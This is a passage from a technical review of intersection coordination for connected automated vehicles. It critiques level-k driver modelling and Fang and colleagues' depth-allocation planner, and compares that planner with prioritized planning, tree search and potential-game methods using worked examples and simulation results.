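Even perfect recordings might not reveal a driver's level. In the two-car game, levels 0 and 2 both go, so seeing a driver go doesn't show which of the two levels the driver is using. If a planner starts with the early highway simulator's proportions of 10% level 0, 60% level 1 and 30% level 2, and the driver goes, the planner rules out level 1 and assigns 25% to level 0 and 75% to level 2. After a thousand similar encounters, the probabilities are still 25% and 75%, because the split between levels 0 and 2 comes entirely from the starting assumption.

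Researchers can tell level-0 and level-2 drivers apart only in situations where the two act differently. In the earlier example, where a car is just leaving the shared area, a level-0 driver stops short but a level-2 driver keeps going. This comparison works only if the researchers have the right level-0 rule, because under a different rule a level-0 driver could also keep going.

Caution can also be mistaken for deeper reasoning. Suppose two drivers each believe there is a 10% chance that the other car will go. One values a collision at −10, as in the two-car game, and the other at −100.

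| Value of a collision | Average payoff from going | Average payoff from waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.7 | 0.1 | go |
| −100 | −7.3 | 0.1 | wait |

The drivers have the same beliefs and reason in the same way, but a planner that assumed −10 for everyone would class the first driver as level 0 or 2 and the second as level 1. Sarkar and Czarnecki acknowledge that our ability to predict what individual drivers value is "severely limited".

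Conversely, a level-1 driver may look cautious only because of the level-0 rule. In simulations of a car merging just before an intersection, Sarkar and colleagues found a crash rate of 2.6% for the earlier level-1 model and 5.2% for the one with the richer level 0. They attribute the earlier model's caution mainly to its assumption that level-0 drivers follow the best-case rule.

The error term λ adds to the uncertainty. A low λ could mean that a driver makes many mistakes, has little preference between actions, or is weighing several goals. It could also mean that the model is wrong. Sarkar and colleagues warn that λ risks becoming a catch-all for these causes. If drivers also change level during an encounter, as Köprülü and Yıldız propose, researchers have to infer both the level and when it changes from the same few seconds of driving.

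Experiments could separate some of these explanations by changing what drivers believe about the other car while keeping the cars' positions the same. For example, researchers could tell some drivers that the other car always yields and others that it never does. A driver who ignores this information behaves like level 0, while one who responds to it is at least reasoning about the other car.

### The distribution of levels

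A planner or simulator also needs an estimate of how common each level is. The April 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes this as a task for future research. It suggests learning the distribution of reasoning depths from observed interactions, and describes that distribution as dependent on the scenario. An estimate from a highway might therefore be of little use at a crossing.

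The closest thing to a measurement is the roughly even split between levels 0 and 1 in Waterloo, but that model had no higher levels. *EvoQRE* argues for quantal response equilibrium on the grounds that researchers can fit it to human data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. Sarkar and Czarnecki estimated their split in the same way, so this advantage is not unique to equilibrium models. The harder problem is that when two levels behave alike, many different distributions of drivers across levels make the data equally probable.

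More recordings of ordinary traffic won't necessarily solve this problem. The review points out that such recordings don't show how people would have reacted if another car had behaved differently, which is what a level is supposed to predict.

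## Does enumerating depths coordinate vehicles better than simpler methods?

Doubts about whether people reason in levels matter less for a planner that uses depth only to assign right of way. Fang and colleagues' planner tries every depth allocation and adopts the one with the best score, which could work well even if no driver reasons in levels. The more important test is whether it gets vehicles through an intersection faster and more safely than simpler methods would.

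### The simulation results

Fang and colleagues tested the planner in three sets of simulations of an unsignalized intersection with four 40-metre approaches. They compared it with two methods that reserve the intersection in order of arrival, either for individual vehicles (first come, first served) or for groups of vehicles in the same stream (batch control).

In the first set, which had only CAVs, average speed was higher with the depth planner than with first come, first served or batch control at every traffic volume. Average speed under first come, first served fell sharply as traffic grew, though below 200 vehicles per hour in each lane it was higher than under batch control. The depth planner outperformed both methods even without its correction for turning vehicles. In an example with eight vehicles, its total delay was about half that of batch control.

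The second set varied the share of CAVs in traffic (100%, 60% and 20%), with simulated human drivers making up the rest and 300 vehicles per hour in each lane. Average speed fell and total delay rose as the share of CAVs fell, but the depth planner did better than batch control on both measures at every share. With more human drivers, the average PET rose, so more time passed between one vehicle and the next, but the shortest PET fell, so the closest encounters were more dangerous. With only CAVs, every PET was at least 1.31 seconds.

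Surprisingly, the depth planner's lowest average speed at any penetration rate was higher than batch control's highest. At 20% penetration, four in five vehicles were simulated humans who drove by the same rules under both methods. Yet changing the method for the remaining fifth affected average speed more than raising the share of CAVs from 20% to 100% under batch control. Either batch control performs very poorly in heavy traffic, or chance played a large part.

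The third set varied the human drivers. At 60% penetration, making half of them conservative raised the share of vehicles slower than 2.4 m/s from 22% to 67%, though total delay hardly changed. Fang and colleagues then copied the driver mix at their Shanghai intersection (13% aggressive, 41% normal and 46% conservative). Replacing the normal drivers with CAVs cut total delay by 42.5%, raised the average speed by 0.3 m/s and lengthened the shortest PET. In one encounter, the CAVs got an aggressive driver to slow down by showing they were willing to go first.

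#### Why the gains are hard to interpret

Each run lasted two minutes. At 300 vehicles per hour, about ten vehicles enter each lane in that time, and at 20% penetration only two of them are CAVs. Fang and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. Two minutes is also too short to show whether a queue would keep growing.

The simulated humans play a Nash equilibrium, with preferences calibrated on 79 real interactions at one intersection. If 13% of these involved aggressive driving, the model of an aggressive driver is based on about ten examples. The simulated humans also choose one action at a time, each lasting a tenth of a second, whereas the CAVs plan whole trajectories. Replacing a human with a CAV therefore adds foresight as well as coordination. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to test CAVs with the same lattice planner but no depth allocation.

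Fang and colleagues do not report computing time, although the planner may need more than a thousand trajectories every tenth of a second. They also do not compare it with a direct search over passing orders, the most relevant alternative. They cite such a method and object that it makes CAVs passively follow a central coordinator. This objection is a reason to prefer a decentralized method, but it does not show that enumerating depths produces better traffic.

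### Priority orders without levels

Robotics has a simpler way to achieve what the depths do here. In prioritized planning, each robot has a rank, and the robots plan one after another. If p₁ is the path of the highest-ranked robot, the rule is:

p_i = the best path for robot i that does not collide with p₁, …, p_(i−1).

*Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) traces this method to 1987 work by Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez. Fang and colleagues' rule would be almost the same if every stream had its own depth, with depth as the rank. The main difference is that the first robot ignores the others, whereas a level-0 vehicle treats them as parked.

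Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intersection Coordination with Priority-Based Search for Autonomous Vehicles* that first come, first served is also prioritized planning, with arrival time as the rank. The simulations therefore compare one way of choosing a priority order with two cruder ones. The depth planner usefully adds a score for each order and a short list of orders to try, but both would work equally well with plain ranks. Only the cap at level 2 comes from level-k reasoning, and it leaves some streams without an order.

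Other researchers use the same two-part structure without levels. *A Computationally Efficient Bi-Level Coordination Framework for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections* uses a tree search for the passing order and a separate planner for the trajectories. *Coordinating CAV Swarms at Intersections with a Deep Learning Model* (2022) also searches over passing orders and treats them as "a cooperation between vehicles rather than a game".

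### When every order fails

Sometimes no priority order works, even though the vehicles could solve the problem by planning together. Suppose a single-lane street has five cells in a row, with a passing bay beside cell 3. Car A starts in cell 1 and must leave through cell 5, while car B starts in cell 5 and must leave through cell 1. At each step, a car can move to the next cell, enter or leave the bay, or wait, but it cannot reverse.

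If A plans first, it ignores B and drives straight through, reaching cell 3 after two steps. B would also reach cell 3 after two steps and could enter the bay only at the third, so the cars would collide. Waiting does not help B, because A needs to pass through its cell. If B plans first, A has the same problem. But if they plan together, A can wait for one step while B pulls into the bay:

| Step | Car A | Car B |
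|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 5 |
| 1 | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| 2 | cell 2 | cell 3 |
| 3 | cell 3 | bay |
| 4 | cell 4 | cell 3 |
| 5 | cell 5 | cell 2 |
| 6 | gone | cell 1 |

Giving A level 0 would not help either. A would treat B as a parked car and stop in front of it.

Ma and colleagues use a similar example to prove that prioritized planning fails on some solvable problems, whatever the priority order. *Joint-Space Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Learned Decentralized Heuristics* (2023) shows this failure with two robots in a corridor with an alcove. A joint planner found the solution, but a sequential planner fixed the first robot's path, which trapped the second.

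*An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) explains that this happens because a priority applies to the whole journey. The higher-ranked car never has to make room, even for a moment. A planner can avoid this by using constraints that each apply to one place at one time. In the example, forbidding A from cell 3 at step 2 is enough to produce the joint plan.

#### Why intersections are easier

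Ordinary intersections rarely cause this kind of failure, because vehicles can wait before the stop line. Li and colleagues prove that every vehicle can then find a safe path, if necessary by waiting until all higher-ranked vehicles have left. *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (Čáp, Novák and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general condition. A solution exists if each robot has a path that avoids the starting positions of lower-ranked robots and the destinations of higher-ranked ones. Planners can guarantee success in such cases by making each robot keep clear of the lower-ranked robots' starting positions. At an intersection, a car must therefore rank below the car in front of it in its lane.

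A bad order at an intersection therefore usually delays vehicles rather than making the problem impossible. But even the best fixed order can be slower than the best plan. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the best plan has one robot go ahead of another at one crossing point and behind it at a later one. The robots' travel times add up to 48 steps under this plan and at least 49 under any fixed order.

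A strict passing order is more restrictive than a priority order. *Multi-agent Path Finding for Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Yan, Zheng and Wu, 2024) describes four small vehicles that approach from four directions at the same time. All four could cross at once, each passing in front of one neighbour and behind another. No passing order can represent this loop, so even under the best order the fourth vehicle has to wait. Prioritized planning would let all four cross at once, because a lower-ranked vehicle only has to avoid the paths of higher-ranked vehicles, not pass after them.

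### Searching for a good order

N vehicles can pass in N! possible orders, and *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* notes that finding the best order can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Planners therefore either search a small part of the orders or, like the depth planner, shorten the list in advance.

Ma and colleagues' priority-based search ranks two robots only when their paths collide:

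1. Plan the fastest path for each robot as if it were alone.
2. Find two robots whose paths collide.
3. Try each of the two ways to rank them, replanning the lower-ranked robot and any robots below it that now collide with a higher-ranked one.
4. Continue with the better option, and return to the other if the first leads to a dead end.
5. Stop when no paths collide.

On small grids, the solutions took at most 4% longer than the best possible ones. On a large map where robots disappeared on arrival, which makes the problem easier, the search took an average of 35 seconds to plan for 600 robots. It examined about 183 partial orders, although 600 robots form almost 180,000 pairs.

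Li and colleagues adapted this search to a simulated intersection with eight entry lanes. The search kept total travel time within 10% of the optimum, whereas first come, first served sometimes took more than twice the optimum. With 40 vehicles in normal traffic, the search's average delay was 0.9 seconds, 0.2 seconds longer than the optimum. It could plan for 62 vehicles within a second in normal traffic and 40 at rush hour.

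#### Tree search over passing orders

Fang and colleagues cite but do not test the Monte Carlo tree search in *Cooperative Driving at Unsignalized Intersections Using Tree Search* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Each branch of the tree adds one vehicle to a partial order. To evaluate a partial order, the search completes it and calculates the total delay. It keeps vehicles in the same lane in their existing order, and next adds a vehicle that would reach every conflict area before the others. If there is no such vehicle, it picks one at random.

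In a test with 20 vehicles and one lane on each approach, the researchers calculated the delay for each of the nearly 10 billion valid orders. The order found by tree search ranked 648th. First come, first served ranked about 4.6 billionth, only slightly better than average. With 50 vehicles, the search examined about two thousand of the more than 10⁴⁶ possible orders in a tenth of a second.

Xu and colleagues also simulated 20 minutes of traffic at an intersection with three lanes on each approach:

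| Vehicles per hour in each lane | Average delay, first come, first served | Average delay, tree search | Vehicles served, first come, first served | Vehicles served, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.3 s | 0.4 s | 589 | 605 |
| 300 | 39.8 s | 1.1 s | 1,095 | 1,168 |
| 450 | 41.7 s | 4.9 s | 1,205 | 1,766 |

At 300 vehicles per hour, the volume Fang and colleagues used for mixed traffic, tree search removed 97% of the delay. A planner can therefore greatly improve on first come, first served without using depths. The intersections and vehicle models differed, however, so this result does not show that tree search would beat the depth planner.

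The search method may matter less than trying many sensible orders. Yan and colleagues compared four methods in the same simulator, with ten seconds of computation for each decision. First come, first served handled 1,740 vehicles per hour and tree search handled 2,050. Random sampling of orders, using rules like those of Xu and colleagues, handled 2,080. Yan and colleagues' own method, a search that ranks vehicles step by step and skips comparisons that cannot matter, reached 2,160. Each figure has a margin of error of 20, so random sampling did at least as well as tree search. However, Yan and colleagues had to write their own version of the tree search because its code was not available.

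#### What ranking whole streams costs

These searches can rank individual vehicles, whereas the depth planner ranks streams. For example, streams A and B might cross at a point that any two cars must pass at least 2 seconds apart. Without other traffic, A's two cars would reach the point after 0 and 3 seconds, and B's two cars after 1 and 4 seconds.

| Order | A's cars pass at | B's cars pass at | Total delay |
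|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A first | 0 s, 3 s | 5 s, 7 s | 7 s |
| Stream B first | 6 s, 8 s | 1 s, 4 s | 11 s |
| Alternating, A first | 0 s, 4 s | 2 s, 6 s | 4 s |

Ranking whole streams causes a delay of at least 7 seconds, compared with 4 seconds if the cars alternate. The depth planner can avoid some of the extra delay by changing the ranks after the first car has passed, but only if the change gives a better score at that moment.

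In return, the planner has a short, predictable list of options. The table compares how the methods scale for N vehicles in n streams, with an example of 24 vehicles in eight streams, one per lane. For joint planning, the example uses the 1,296 plans per vehicle from the earlier recursion.

| Method | What it may have to calculate | Example | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | N trajectories | 24 trajectories | under 1 s in Li and colleagues' tests |
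| Depth allocation | n(n − 1)N trajectories | 1,344 trajectories | none |
| Priority-based search | up to about N³ trajectories | about 13,000 at most | 62 vehicles in 1 s |
| Tree search over orders | as many orders as time allows | up to 4 × 10¹⁷ orders | about 2,000 orders in 0.1 s |
| Joint planning | up to 1,296^N combinations | 5 × 10⁷⁴ combinations | often over 10 times slower than priority-based search |

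At a given intersection, n is fixed, so the number of trajectories for the depth planner grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles. This advantage comes from grouping vehicles into streams, which a prioritized planner could do in the same way.

Optimization software can rule out most combinations, so joint planners do not have to try them all. Huang, Shen and Ma (2024) use such software to choose paths and timing together in *A Universal Cooperative Decision-Making Framework for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that game-based methods rarely reach the best result for the group because they usually assume that drivers are selfish. Fang and colleagues avoid this assumption for CAVs by maximizing a shared score, but their planner can choose only from the allocations on its list.

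### Getting every vehicle to adopt the same order

Ties and small differences in sensor data can lead CAVs to adopt different allocations. Fang and colleagues do not specify how each vehicle would check that the others had reached the same one. Suppose eight CAVs calculate the allocation separately, and each has a 1% chance of getting a different result from the rest. At least one would disagree in about 8% of updates. With ten updates a second and independent errors, they would have about a 55% chance of disagreeing at least once each second. Real errors would not be independent, and many would be harmless, but frequent replanning gives the vehicles more opportunities to disagree.

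Li and colleagues avoid the problem with a central intersection manager, which calculates the plan and sends each vehicle an entry time and speed. The vehicle accepts these, and the manager then confirms. *Priority-based coordination of autonomous and legacy vehicles at intersection* (2014) describes a controller that adds each newly admitted vehicle at the bottom of the existing order, so a new arrival cannot take the right of way from a vehicle that is already crossing. Vehicles without permission stop at the line, so a lost message would cause a delay instead of a collision.

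A central manager is not essential. Čáp and colleagues let robots run prioritized planning on their own computers and exchange the results, and they prove that the process ends. However, they assume that every message eventually arrives, and in the order sent. The depth planner could use either approach among CAVs, though human drivers would not take part.

### Drivers who ignore their place in the order

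The allocation does not bind human drivers, so a CAV with a higher right of way may have to brake for someone who was supposed to wait. The planner's scores for allocations also become unreliable, because they are based on trajectories that the humans may not follow.

Passing-order methods have the same weakness. At an intersection with only CAVs, a central manager can enforce the best of billions of orders, but a single impatient human driver can make that order useless. In mixed traffic, quickly detecting that someone isn't following the order may therefore matter more than planning a better one.

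Connectivity could help if human-driven cars received advice. The Tongji researchers tried this in the field tests of their 2026 framework by recommending a speed to a driver, who was free to ignore it. The driver first considered accelerating, then noticed several vehicles approaching quickly and followed the advice. This shows that advice can work, but one driver under test conditions is weak evidence of how often people would comply.

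### What the Tongji researchers have used since

Fang and colleagues' 2026 framework, the adaptive potential game, no longer assigns depths. They still describe level-k reasoning as viable and give no specific reason for abandoning it. They criticize game-theoretic methods in general, many of which assume that drivers are either purely cooperative or purely competitive. They also argue that drivers resist giving up their own preferences for the group's benefit.

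The framework starts from what each vehicle wants. A vehicle's utility consists of a term for its own progress and comfort, r_i, and a term g_ij for its interaction with each other vehicle j. The interaction term is larger when the two vehicles would reach their conflict point at more widely separated times. The system's utility is

S = Σ r_i(a_i) + Σ g_ij(a_i, a_j),

where a_i is vehicle i's action and the second sum counts each pair once. If one vehicle changes its action, S changes by exactly as much as that vehicle's own utility, so maximizing S gives a Nash equilibrium.

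The planner then adds two sets of weights. One set gives more influence to vehicles that contribute more to the system's utility, such as those already in the intersection. The other represents each human driver's preferences, and the planner updates these weights by comparing the driver's actions with its predictions. Each interaction term depends on both vehicles' weights. If the weights differ, a change in S no longer exactly matches a vehicle's own gain, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

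Fang and colleagues say that maximizing one function also prevents vehicles from choosing different equilibria, because it has a unique global optimum. But their own proof allows for more than one maximum. In the two-car game from the start, the function with the required property has these values:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −8 | 3 |
| **A waits** | 3 | 0 |

The two equilibria tie at 3, so identical cars still need a tie-breaking rule or a shared calculation.

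#### Results against other methods

The researchers tested the framework in 100 trials at each penetration rate, with eight vehicles per trial. They compared it with other methods, including a cooperative game, a tree search and a path-finding method. The last two appear to be those of Xu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues. The table shows collision rates.

| Penetration rate | Potential game | Cooperative game | Tree search | Path finding |
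|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 1% | 9% | 9% | 23% |
| 50% | 1% | 11% | 9% | 18% |
| 62.5% | 0% | 18% | 7% | 19% |
| 75% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 87.5% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each rate is a share of the 100 trials, the potential game had two collisions in 500 trials that mixed CAVs with human drivers, compared with 32 for tree search, 57 for the cooperative game and 71 for path finding. No method had a collision when every vehicle was a CAV. Fang and colleagues attribute this to all the vehicles following the same decision logic, which assumes that the vehicles agree.

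Learning the drivers' preferences seems to account for part of the advantage. When neither set of weights was updated, the share of trials in which every vehicle crossed within 40 seconds without a collision fell from 93% to 79% at 37.5% penetration, but only from 99% to 96% with no human drivers. The simulated humans again played a game calibrated on the Shanghai recordings, so they suited a planner that treats drivers as players in a game.

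None of the competing methods is the planner that searches over depths. The cooperative game is the most similar because it also maximizes a joint reward, but we cannot infer from its poor results how the depth planner would have performed.

The field tests combined two or three real CAVs with virtual human-driven vehicles. In one run, two CAVs using a startup's commercial software met a human driver, and all three stopped. The human left first, but safety drivers had to take over both CAVs. With the potential game, the CAVs crossed without getting stuck, even with three more virtual vehicles. The human driver in that run also received speed advice, so the software was not the only difference.

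Several of the same researchers developed another method, described in *A Game-Theoretic Framework of Interaction and Cooperative Driving for CAVs* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It treats all the CAVs as a single leader and each human driver as a follower. The CAVs maximize their combined reward, assuming that each human will choose the best response to them. The planner predicts what the humans will do instead of assigning them a turn, and it updates its model of each driver during the encounter.

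Cui and colleagues report that their method had a success rate 35 to 55% higher than reinforcement learning methods, and an average speed 0.1 to 0.6 m/s higher than methods that enforce strict safety guarantees. The project's web page, *A Game-based Framework for Cooperative Driving at Mixed Un-signalized Intersections*, lists comparisons with a first-in, first-out method, a car-following method and reinforcement learning, but not with a level-k planner. The researchers also had three people with different driving styles each drive among three CAVs in a simulator. This tests whether the method can adapt to real drivers, but three people are too few to estimate how often it would fail.
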